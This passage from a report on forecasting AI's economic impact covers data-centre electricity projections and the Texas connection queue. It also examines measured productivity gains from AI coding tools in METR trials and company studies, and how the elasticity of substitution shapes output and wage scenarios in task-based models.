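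An annual average also doesn't show the short-term changes in load that matter to a grid operator. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the load of servers in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second.

### The IEA's figures for 2024, 2025 and 2030

The 2025 edition of the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimated that data centres worldwide used about 415 TWh in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of all electricity. Its central case projected about 945 TWh for 2030. The 2026 edition estimates that they used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17 per cent in a year, and its central case for 2030 is 950 TWh.

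The 2030 figure changed by only about half a per cent between editions, although the evidence behind it changed a good deal. Large technology companies plan to raise capital spending by another 75 per cent in 2026, which supports a higher figure. Shortages of memory chips, electrical equipment and grid connections support a lower one, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. The agency now considers the more aggressive cases less likely in the near term but sees more room for high growth after 2030.

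Global use has to grow by about 14 per cent a year from 2025 to reach 950 TWh. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent in 2025. In the central case it triples by 2030, which requires growth of about 25 per cent a year. The forecast therefore assumes that growth in AI electricity use slows, and it would be far too low if the 2025 rate continued.

Like Berkeley Lab, the IEA relies mainly on industry forecasts of server shipments. It also publishes a measure of utilisation, the load factor, which is average power use as a share of capacity. The data file for the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) lists load factors by region alongside installed capacity, power usage effectiveness (PUE) and electricity use, so readers can see whether a forecast changed because of more equipment or heavier use of it.

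The IEA and Berkeley Lab give similar figures for US consumption in 2024 but very different ones for 2030. The IEA's 2025 edition had consumption rising by about 240 TWh, or 130 per cent, between 2024 and 2030, which implies about 185 TWh in 2024, close to Berkeley Lab's estimate of 192 TWh. For 2030, the IEA's figure is about 430 TWh and Berkeley Lab's is 649 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments of servers and AI chips.

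### Requested and built capacity

Developers have to ask the grid operator for a connection for each data centre they plan, so some forecasters use the queue of requests to estimate demand further ahead. Many of these projects will never be built, so the forecaster has to multiply the requested capacity by a realisation rate, the share that developers eventually build.

In August 2026, connection requests to the main grid operator in Texas, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), came to about 474 GW, roughly 90 per cent of it for data centres. Utility Dive (2026) notes that the total is more than five times ERCOT's record peak demand, and that experts think a substantial part may be speculative or duplicate. For example, a developer might request connections at several sites but intend to build at only one.

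The capacity shrinks quickly at later stages of the process. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) gives the figure for the first batch study, ERCOT's new joint assessment of many projects. The March figures come from lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, an unofficial compilation of ERCOT's slides.

| Stage in Texas | Capacity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All requests from large users | 474 GW | August 2026 |
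| Submitted to the first batch study | About 205 GW | August 2026 |
| Through technical checks, awaiting final approval | About 6.6 GW | August 2026 |
| Approved to switch on | 9.0 GW | March 2026 |
| Observed operating | 3.9 GW | March 2026 |

The 3.9 GW in operation was about 0.9 per cent of the queue at the time, which was about 439 GW. That is too low to use as a realisation rate, because most requests are recent and their developers have had no time to build. The queue was about 38 GW in 2022. If all the capacity now operating came from that queue, about 10 per cent of it has been built and about 24 per cent approved. These figures are rough, since some of the operating sites may have applied later. A proper estimate would follow each year's requests separately until developers built or withdrew them.

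About 427 GW of the queue is for data centres. As in the product formula, the extra load is this capacity multiplied by the share that developers build (the realisation rate) and the average share of connected power they draw. If they build 10 per cent and draw half of the connected power, the extra load is about 21 GW, or 187 TWh a year, nearly as much as all US data centres used in 2024. With the same average draw, a realisation rate of 1 per cent gives 2 GW and a rate of 24 per cent gives 51 GW.

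ERCOT's preliminary forecast implied a much higher rate. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that the forecast, issued in April, put peak demand at about 368 GW in 2032, compared with a record of 85.5 GW. Large projects accounted for more than 250 GW of the forecast peak, over half the size of the August queue. By comparison, Berkeley Lab's reference case requires about 104 GW of new data-centre connections across the United States between 2024 and 2030, less than a quarter of what data centres have requested in Texas alone.

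On 3 August 2026, the state's governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data centres in the queue. Three days later, according to the law firm Seyfarth, his office described the order as a pause on all pending connection requests until each project passes the audit. Even projects awaiting final approval must be audited, and ERCOT planned to file its report by 10 December. The pause delays construction, so fewer sites will open soon. The audit could provide the best evidence so far on how many requests are duplicates or have no real project behind them.

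### The claim that the internet used 8 per cent of US electricity

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills published an article in *Forbes* called "Dig More Coal—The PCs Are Coming". It summarised a report by Mills for the Greening Earth Society, a group funded by coal interests. According to RMI's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins about the electricity used*, its main claims were that the internet used 8 per cent of US electricity in 1998 and would use half by 2008. A later Berkeley Lab (2001) article gives the forecast as half within two decades. Mills also estimated that the whole digital economy used 13 per cent.

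Mills made a bottom-up estimate of 295 TWh by multiplying the number of devices by their power and hours of use. Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues at Berkeley Lab checked it item by item in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (1999) and found the largest errors were in the power per device.

| Equipment | Mills's estimate | Koomey and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mainframe computers of large internet companies | 72 TWh | 5.5 TWh |
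| Computers hosting other websites | 52 TWh | 2.1 TWh |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 TWh | 4.8 TWh |
| Office PCs | 44 TWh | 7.2 TWh |
| Home PCs | 31 TWh | 5 TWh |
| Total, including routers and manufacturing | 295 TWh | About one-eighth as much |

Mills assumed that each mainframe used 250 kilowatts around the clock, including cooling, which was close to the power of one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Koomey and colleagues started from a typical new IBM mainframe with a rated power of 6.4 kilowatts. They halved that, because electronic equipment usually draws between a third and a half of its rated power, then quadrupled the result to allow for attached equipment. Cooling added 50 per cent, bringing the total to 19.2 kilowatts.

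Mills had counted each website as a separate computer, although one computer can host dozens of sites. Koomey and colleagues assumed five sites per computer and cut the power of each computer to a fifth, which together reduced the estimate for websites 25-fold. Five sites per computer was a guess, and they called their whole estimate preliminary.

Mills also assumed that a personal computer and its attached equipment used 1,000 watts. He defended the figure by pointing out he had counted only 12 hours of use a week, when many computers were on for 50 hours or more at 200 to 300 watts. The two calculations give similar totals, but Koomey and colleagues replied that most of the extra hours had nothing to do with the internet. Measurements showed that a typical computer and monitor used about 135 watts. For home use, Koomey's team assumed 200 watts and seven hours a week.

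The full study that followed gave firmer figures. By the end of 1999, all US office and network equipment, connected to the internet or not, used about 74 TWh, or 2 per cent of the country's electricity. Adding telephone switching and the manufacture of chips and computers brought the total to about 3 per cent, compared with Mills's figure of 13 per cent.

### The end of flat demand

Events after 1999 seemed to support the sceptics. Electricity use by US data centres rose in the early 2000s but barely grew between 2008 and 2014, even as internet traffic grew rapidly. Companies had moved work into large data centres with better cooling, and software that let several programs share one server had raised utilisation. It became reasonable to expect efficiency gains to offset growth in demand.

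That expectation has since proved wrong. The Star's *US data-center power use could nearly triple by 2028* (2024) reports Berkeley Lab's finding that servers with graphics chips, the kind that run AI, more than doubled the sector's electricity use in the six years from 2017. The sector's use rose another 14 per cent in 2024 and was projected to rise 22 per cent in 2025 and 29 per cent in 2026. When the laboratory published its 2016 report, AI servers used about 2 per cent of all server electricity, so rapid growth in them could barely affect the total. In the reference case for 2030, they use 84 per cent. Jonathan Koomey, who led the work challenging Mills's figures, co-wrote the 2024 edition that documented the surge.

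The size of the surge still depends partly on assumptions, because Berkeley Lab's figures for past consumption are also modelled. Its first estimate for 2023 was 176 TWh, while the 2026 edition implies about 168 TWh, after the team reduced its counts of chip shipments and its assumed power for inference servers. That revision is far too small to remove the growth since 2017. The growth does not vindicate Mills's forecast, however, since data centres used 4.7 per cent of US electricity in 2024, and Berkeley Lab's highest case for 2030, which raises every uncertain assumption at once, reaches 15.3 per cent.

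## Assumed and measured gains per task

After deciding how much work AI will take part in, a forecaster still needs the gain per task to complete the product formula. Most forecasters average the results of a few experiments and apply that average to every task they count. Acemoglu's 27 per cent saving is one such average, and the other savings listed in the section on exposure start at 25 to 30 per cent.

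A percentage gain in productivity corresponds to a smaller percentage saving in time. In the 2023 essay by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, AI makes cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive, which means they need 23 per cent less time for each piece of work. A 30 per cent saving in time would mean 43 per cent more output an hour. A forecaster who enters the essay's figure as a saving in time therefore overstates the time saved by 30 per cent.

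The experiments cover only a few kinds of work, mainly writing, customer support and programming, and often use small, well-defined tasks. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, finished in 56 per cent less time. Such tasks are a small part of most programmers' work, and the model's training data probably included many similar servers.

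### METR's 2025 trial

METR tested AI on real work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and reported how long each one took. When they could use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

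The developers defined the tasks before random assignment, so AI could not raise the measured gain by producing longer code or splitting a job into smaller pieces. Studies that count lines of code or finished changes lack this protection.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
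| The developers, before the work | −24% |
| The developers, after the work | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent slower, so a small slowdown is more plausible than a large speed-up. The developers' predicted times correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they got the direction of AI's effect wrong even after doing the work. This matters for the profitable share too, since firms that misjudge AI's benefits may keep paying for tools that save them nothing.

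Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The AI was also unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. The developers' optimism about AI probably led them to use it where it did not help. The team warns against generalising and considers large gains plausible in small new projects or unfamiliar code.

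### METR's follow-up

METR (2026) began a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can write and test code on their own. It covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the 2025 trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, with a range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so both ranges include no effect.

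METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5 per cent of the time on six of them and 50 per cent on the other four. The true average saving is 23 per cent. If the developer leaves two of those four tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is about 16 per cent.

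METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than its estimates but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the overall saving at about 6 per cent. An adjustment for the missing tasks and developers, deliberately chosen to give a high estimate, raises this to 20 per cent.

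The 2025 trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid doing them without AI. He also thought that newer models needed far less guidance, and that citing the slowdown three months later would be a mistake.

METR could keep people from withholding tasks by assigning each person to work with or without AI throughout. But even more AI enthusiasts might then refuse to join, and the experiment would need more people to detect the same effect. The researchers could also prevent withholding by setting fixed tasks themselves, but that would bring back the artificial exercises that METR had tried to avoid.

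### From faster coding to finished software

Company records cover far more people than trials and follow them for longer, but the AI use they record isn't randomly assigned. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the team has accepted. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

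The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure, rose by a factor of 2.31. Both increases include more than the gain from AI, because output also rose for reasons that affected everyone at the company. To isolate that gain, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate was 1.46 times.

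Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, so a study lasting a few weeks would have missed most of the gain. But heavy use may partly result from high output, since developers who write more code also use more AI. The average effect of adoption over the whole period ranges from 14 to 42 per cent, depending on the statistical method.

The company gave its staff unlimited AI budgets, and He and colleagues suggest treating their estimate as an upper bound for the industry. The gain was 44 per cent in projects started since 2022, but a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. That is consistent with the slowdown METR found on mature code.

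The gain per task is meant to be a fall in cost, so it should include the price of the AI. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. If a developer costs $15,000 a month, $856 adds about 6 per cent. With 1.46 times the output, the time per pull request falls by 32 per cent, but the cost falls by only 28 per cent. Extra work for reviewers would reduce the saving further.

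That extra work was large, as the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and by the end AI reviewed most pull requests. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, but reversals would not reveal slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

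Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the later steps for more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when far fewer people used such tools. Commits (saved batches of code changes) rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete a line of code. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent.

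Much less of this reached users. The number of projects people worked on rose by 50 per cent and the number of releases, or published versions of software, by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute these smaller gains to the steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and deciding what to publish. In the four app marketplaces they examined, the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data do not show which. The study leaves out software that companies build for internal use.

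The next table converts these results into savings per unit of work, assuming that developers' hours did not change. It then replaces the 27 per cent saving in Acemoglu's draft calculation with each of these savings in turn. This applies results from programming to the whole economy, so the last column shows only how much the forecast changes with the assumed saving.

| Source of the gain | Change with AI | Saving per unit | TFP gain over ten years |
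|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 trial | 19% more time | −19% | −0.5% |
| METR follow-up, new recruits | 4% less time | 4% | 0.1% |
| METR follow-up, returning developers | 18% less time | 18% | 0.5% |
| Demirer and colleagues, releases | 30% more output | 23% | 0.6% |
| Acemoglu's assumption | 27% less cost | 27% | 0.7% |
| He and colleagues, pull requests | 46% more output | 32% | 0.8% |
| Demirer and colleagues, commits | 180% more output | 64% | 1.7% |

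The figures for releases and commits come from the same study, yet one forecast is almost three times the other. Which figure to use depends on which wages the forecaster has counted as exposed. The gain in commits is the closer match if exposure covers only pay for writing code, while the gain in releases is closer if it covers developers' whole pay, including pay for reviewing and publishing. Some economic models already include a penalty for work that AI does not speed up (see the section on substitution between AI and human labour), so using the gain in releases in them could count the same bottleneck twice.

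The share of work done with AI is also a poor guide to the gain in output. According to *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the dataset for a study in *Science*, AI writes about 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, and this has raised code contributions by 3.6 per cent. Dividing 3.6 by 29 gives a gain of about 12 per cent on the work AI does.

### The discount for failed attempts

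Anthropic uses conversations with Claude, rather than experiments, to estimate gains per task. Claude reads anonymised transcripts and estimates how long each task would take a person alone and how long it took with AI. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, January 2026) combined the savings across occupations and estimated that widespread use would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US growth in output per worker for ten years, which matched the company's earlier estimate.

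That calculation treats every attempt as a success. Claude also judged whether each conversation had achieved its purpose, and about two-thirds of those on Claude.ai had. Anthropic multiplied the time saved on each task by the task's success rate, so a 30-minute saving with a 66 per cent success rate counts as 20 minutes. This reduced the total to 1.2 points a year. For the programming interface that businesses use to build Claude into their own software, the total fell to 1.0 because success rates there are lower.

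This discount leaves out the time people lose on failures. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, AI succeeds 66 per cent of the time, and a failed attempt is worthless. The person then spends time on every AI attempt, plus 60 minutes doing the task by hand in 34 per cent of cases.

| Time for one attempt with AI | Saving if it always worked | Saving after Anthropic's discount | Actual average saving |
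|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 54 minutes | 36 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | −5 minutes |

The discount works well when an attempt is very quick, but when checking and correcting take up most of the time, it can show a saving where AI actually loses time. Anthropic's figures are closer to the first row, since Claude estimates that AI makes high-school-level tasks 9 times faster and college-level tasks 12 times faster. These speed-ups are far larger than any measured in the trials above, and they come from a model assessing its own maker's product. METR's developers also overestimated their savings, even though they had done the work themselves.

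Users also choose which tasks to bring to Claude. If they avoid tasks they expect it to fail at, its success rate on all the tasks in a forecast would be lower than the measured rate. In a later report, from March, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10 per cent higher success rate. Some of that difference may come from learning, and some from disappointed users giving up.

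Anthropic also tested its assumption that faster tasks can make up for slow ones within a job. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the tasks in an occupation, the 1.8-point estimate fell to between 0.7 and 0.9, before the success discount was applied. With both adjustments, it was 0.8 for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the business interface.

Applying a success discount to METR's results would count failures twice, because the developers in its study recorded the time they needed to finish each task, including any failed attempts with AI.

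### Are the measured gains too high or too low?

Sceptics argue that researchers test easy tasks on willing users, and that savings will shrink as AI spreads to harder work. Acemoglu lowers his own forecast for this reason. The small gains on older code that He and colleagues found at one company support this view, as does the slowdown METR measured. Anthropic's data suggest the opposite: success rates are lower on complex tasks, but the time saved more than makes up for it. That evidence is weaker because it depends on Claude's estimates of time.

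Optimists reply that the experiments test old models. When METR's 2025 paper appeared in July, newer models than those it tested were already available, and Anthropic's January report used conversations that predate its Opus 4.5 model. The gains have grown with each type of tool. In Demirer and colleagues' data, code completion alone raised releases by 10 per cent and all the tools together raised them by 30 per cent, so a forecast that held the gain at the level of the earliest tools would have been too low by a factor of three.

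It is harder to tell how much of the growth comes from better models and how much from practice. He et al. tried to separate the two by looking for jumps in output after each major model release. The same test found an equally large effect in August 2025, when there was no release, so it could not detect the models' contribution. A forecast that raises the gain every year because models improve goes beyond this evidence. Holding the gain constant is no safer, because it assumes that neither models nor users will get better.

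A saving of 20 to 30 per cent per finished piece of programming work is a reasonable reading of these studies, with wide uncertainty on both sides. Applying that figure to every exposed task is harder to justify. Demirer and colleagues call software by far the most advanced use of generative AI and warn that their numbers may not apply to other fields.

### What executives report and expect

Firm surveys measure the combined result of exposure, use and gain per task. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI's effect on sales per employee. The US part is the Atlanta Fed survey discussed in the section on uptake.

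Of the executives surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026, 89 per cent said that AI had made no difference to output per worker over the previous three years, and the average reported gain was 0.29 per cent. That is about 0.1 percentage points a year, close to Acemoglu's forecast when that forecast is converted to output per worker. Over the next three years, the executives expected an average gain of 1.4 per cent, almost five times as large, and those in the United States expected 2.3 per cent.

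The averages depend on how Yotzov and colleagues converted ranges into numbers. Executives picked a range, and the researchers counted any gain above 5 per cent as 7.5 per cent and any smaller gain as 2.5 per cent. The 12 per cent of firms that expected a gain above 5 per cent account for 0.9 points of the 1.4 per cent average expected gain. If those firms' expected gains averaged 15 per cent instead, the overall average would be 2.3 per cent.

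Yotzov and colleagues trust the expectations partly because the same executives' forecasts of sales and jobs have matched what happened a year later. But a firm can look up its sales. To measure the effect of AI, it would also need to know what sales would have been without it, which nobody observes. METR's developers had the same difficulty, predicting the length of their tasks fairly well but the effect of AI badly.

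The small past gain and the executives' forecast cover different years, so the gain does not show that the forecast has failed. Tools and use both changed quickly during the survey period. In Britain, the expected three-year gain rose from 1.5 to 1.9 per cent between early 2025 and the following winter. A fair test would be to ask the same firms at the end of 2028 how much they had gained from AI since the survey.

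## Substitution between AI and human labour

The gain per task applies only to work that uses AI. If contract review became free, a law firm would still have to pay lawyers to meet clients and appear in court, and extra reviews could not make up for a missed court date. The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), measures how easily cheap work can replace expensive work.

σ is the percentage change in the ratio of two quantities when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If reviews become 10 per cent cheaper relative to court work and the firm responds by buying about 5 per cent more reviews per court appearance, σ is 0.5. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and the firm spends a smaller share of its budget on reviews after their price falls. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and that share grows. At exactly 1 the share stays the same, as the simple product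 formula assumes.

### What happens if half of all work becomes free

Most task models combine the tasks with a constant-elasticity production function, in which σ stays the same however far prices move. For two tasks it is

Y = (s₁x₁^r + s₂x₂^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of the two tasks as multiples of today's, s₁ and s₂ are their shares of today's spending, and Y is total output as a multiple of today's.

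With a σ of 0.5, r is −1, so output is 1 divided by the average of the quantities' reciprocals, weighted by spending shares. Suppose each task takes half of spending. If reviews double and court work stays the same, the average of 0.5 and 1 is 0.75, so output is 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33 times today's. If reviews become free and unlimited, their term drops to zero, the average falls to 0.5, and output reaches its limit of twice today's.

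If σ, the elasticity of substitution between two halves of all work, is below 1, making one half free and unlimited multiplies output by at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), as long as the other half does not change.

| σ | Half of tasks doubled | Half of tasks multiplied by ten | Half of tasks unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 2.9 | 512 |
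| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | No limit |

The value of σ matters little if a forecaster expects AI to double half of the economy's work, because every value in the table gives a rise of 25 to 41 per cent. It determines the result if the forecaster expects that work to become almost free.

The limit in the last column doubles if everyone who did the free tasks moves to the other half of the tasks and is as productive there. With a σ of 0.5, it rises from two to four times today's output. In their working paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti assume that workers do move.

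### Replacement ratios and the automation share

A replacement ratio, such as one AI agent doing the work of three people, compares how much an agent and a person produce at one task. It does not measure how much of that task people will want once it is cheaper.

Suppose a tool lets one person review three times as many contracts, a replacement ratio of three, and the price of a review falls by two-thirds while everything else stays the same. The effect on working hours then depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5, firms order 1.7 times as many reviews and hours fall to 58 per cent of their original level. If σ is 1, they order three times as many and hours do not change. If σ is 2, they order nine times as many and hours triple.

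The automation share is the fraction of AI-performed work that AI does without a worker. Korinek and colleagues based their range for it partly on records of how people use Claude. About half of use on Claude.ai, and about three-quarters of use through the interface for businesses, looks like delegation. The automation share can change while σ stays the same.

σ describes only how the outputs of different tasks combine, not whether a machine can replace the person doing a task. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which models private firms and public services, machines and people are perfect substitutes within any task that machines can do, as in Korinek and colleagues' model.

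### Where the published values come from

Korinek and colleagues take their σ of 0.5 from a 2022 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. The value originally comes from a 2019 estimate by the economist Anders Humlum for three broad groups of occupations.

The model treats each contract review as a separate item, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, sets how easily a review by AI can replace the same review by a person. The value used for σ is a figure for whole groups of occupations, which is weak evidence for how well AI and a person can replace each other on a single task. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

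Jones and Tonetti start instead from estimates of how readily firms replace labour with capital. Firms can do more of the tasks that machines already perform, or give machines tasks that people perform now. σ covers only the first response, so the measured elasticity between capital and labour, which reflects both, should be at least as large as σ. Gechert and colleagues' survey of past studies found an average elasticity of 0.3. Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval find 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits and set σ at 0.3.

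By their argument, a forecaster who uses Oberfield and Raval's 0.7 as σ is treating an upper bound as an estimate. In the example above, this raises the limit on output from 1.35 times today's level to 5 times.

All these estimates rely on ordinary differences in wages and prices, so they are a weak guide to what would happen if the price of some work fell by 99 per cent. Suppose a task takes 2 per cent of a firm's budget. If it becomes 10 per cent cheaper, its share falls to 1.90 per cent with a σ of 0.5 and to 1.98 per cent with a σ of 0.9, a difference that is hard to detect in noisy data. If it becomes 99 per cent cheaper, its share falls to 0.2 per cent with a σ of 0.5 and to 1.3 per cent with a σ of 0.9. σ might also change when the price falls that far. Firms might redesign their work around the cheap task, which would raise σ, or run out of uses for it, which would lower σ.

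Computers are the best example of a very large fall in price. According to Jones and Tonetti, a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of US private business income that pays for information technology, which rose from 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom around 2000, has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. If σ is below 1, the share should fall as the price falls. However, the evidence does not establish the value of σ, and it comes from a period when computers could not do most of the work done alongside them.

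### The Anthropic Institute model

Korinek and colleagues build each of their three scenarios for 2030 from five paths, three of which are for the exposure, diffusion share and gain per task in the product formula. Exposure starts at 14 per cent and diffusion at 10 per cent in mid-2026, and both follow logistic curves to their 2030 values. The gain per task stays constant in the modest scenario and rises linearly in the other two.

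The other two paths, the automation share and the reinstatement ratio, are constant within each scenario. The reinstatement ratio is the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task AI takes over. In the substantial scenario, AI takes part in 12 per cent (0.30 × 0.40) of the work people did before AI and does three-quarters of that outright, which removes 9 per cent of people's tasks. One new task appears for every four removed, so the net loss is 6.75 per cent.

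| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New labour tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Net loss of labour tasks | 1% | 6.75% | 27% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
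| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the model, AI can affect cognitive jobs, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. Displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations, where they are at a disadvantage, and the search takes time. In the extreme scenario, the work of electricians and nursing aides becomes scarce relative to everything else the economy produces, so their wages rise by a third while office wages fall.

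The reinstatement ratio of 0.5 in the modest scenario comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's historical work. They found that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but grew at about half the rate of automation from 1987 to 2017. Those are averages over decades, whereas the model applies the ratio over less than four years and treats each new task as filled as soon as it appears.

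New work has tended to arrive more slowly than that. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite an estimate that about 60 per cent of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. But job titles added during the 1980s accounted for only 3.8 per cent of work in 1990, thirteen years after the first mass-market personal computers. Titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4 per cent in 2000. A ratio of 0.5 may therefore be reasonable over a generation but too high for 2030. Esposito and Zhang also warn that official statistics err in the opposite direction, because they record new work late and so overstate displacement for years.

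Korinek and colleagues also ran the model on the expectations of US adults they surveyed in August 2026. The median result was a GDP 8.6 per cent higher than without AI, and the middle half of results ran from 3 to 19 per cent. The median is close to the result of the substantial scenario, so that scenario matches common expectations, but this is weak evidence that it will happen.

### What moves output and what moves wages

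In the model, AI raises TFP by the same amount whether it replaces workers or assists them, because it lowers the cost of the task equally either way. The automation share determines how much extra capital firms need and how the gains are split between workers and the owners of capital.

Korinek and colleagues also assume that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in its rental cost. In their substantial scenario, the average wage would be 5.5 per cent higher than without AI if the rental cost did not rise. But demand for machines pushes the rental cost up by 4.6 per cent, which cuts the wage gain to 1.9 per cent before accounting for unemployment.

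They vary the supply of capital but not σ. The next table shows solutions to their equations for the substantial scenario, with one input changed at a time. The calculations leave out unemployment and AI's small effect on research, so the first row differs slightly from the published results.

| Input changed | GDP, compared with no AI | Average wage, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.9% | +1.7% |
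| σ of 0.3 instead of 0.5 | +8.7% | +1.6% |
| σ of 0.9 instead of 0.5 | +9.4% | +2.0% |
| AI only assists workers | +4.6% | +4.1% |
| One new labour task for every automated task | +3.0% | +4.9% |
| Capital hard to add (supply elasticity of 1) | +6.8% | −2.0% |
| Unlimited capital at today's rental cost | +10.8% | +5.3% |

σ hardly matters here, because AI takes part in only 12 per cent of the work and makes it 57 per cent more productive, which is far from making it free. Even with the extreme scenario's inputs, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.9 moves the GDP gain only from 42 to 48 per cent. A weak estimate of σ is therefore a small problem for a forecast to 2030 and a serious one for a forecast of an economy where machines do most of the work.

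Automation raises output but holds down wages. If AI only assisted workers and automated no tasks, GDP would rise about half as much and the average wage more than twice as much. When AI takes over a task, firms install machines to do it, which adds to output, but the pay for that task goes to the machines' owners. A GDP forecast alone is therefore a poor guide to wages.

The supply of capital can determine whether wages rise or fall. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues find that if capital is hard to add, the average wage ends up 9.2 per cent lower than without AI and GDP rises by 21 per cent. If capital is unlimited, the average wage ends up 30.1 per cent higher and GDP rises by 43 per cent. They chose a fairly generous supply because much of the capital is computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two.

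How fast pay adjusts determines whether cognitive workers lose wages or jobs. In the extreme scenario, if their pay adjusted immediately, it would fall 42 per cent below its path without AI and only 2.6 per cent of them would be unemployed. If their pay adjusted very slowly, it would end up 2.8 per cent above that path, but 24 per cent of them would be unemployed.

### The case for complements

According to the weak-links argument, the scarcest essential task limits total output, so progress on the other tasks matters less and less. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices at great speed while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

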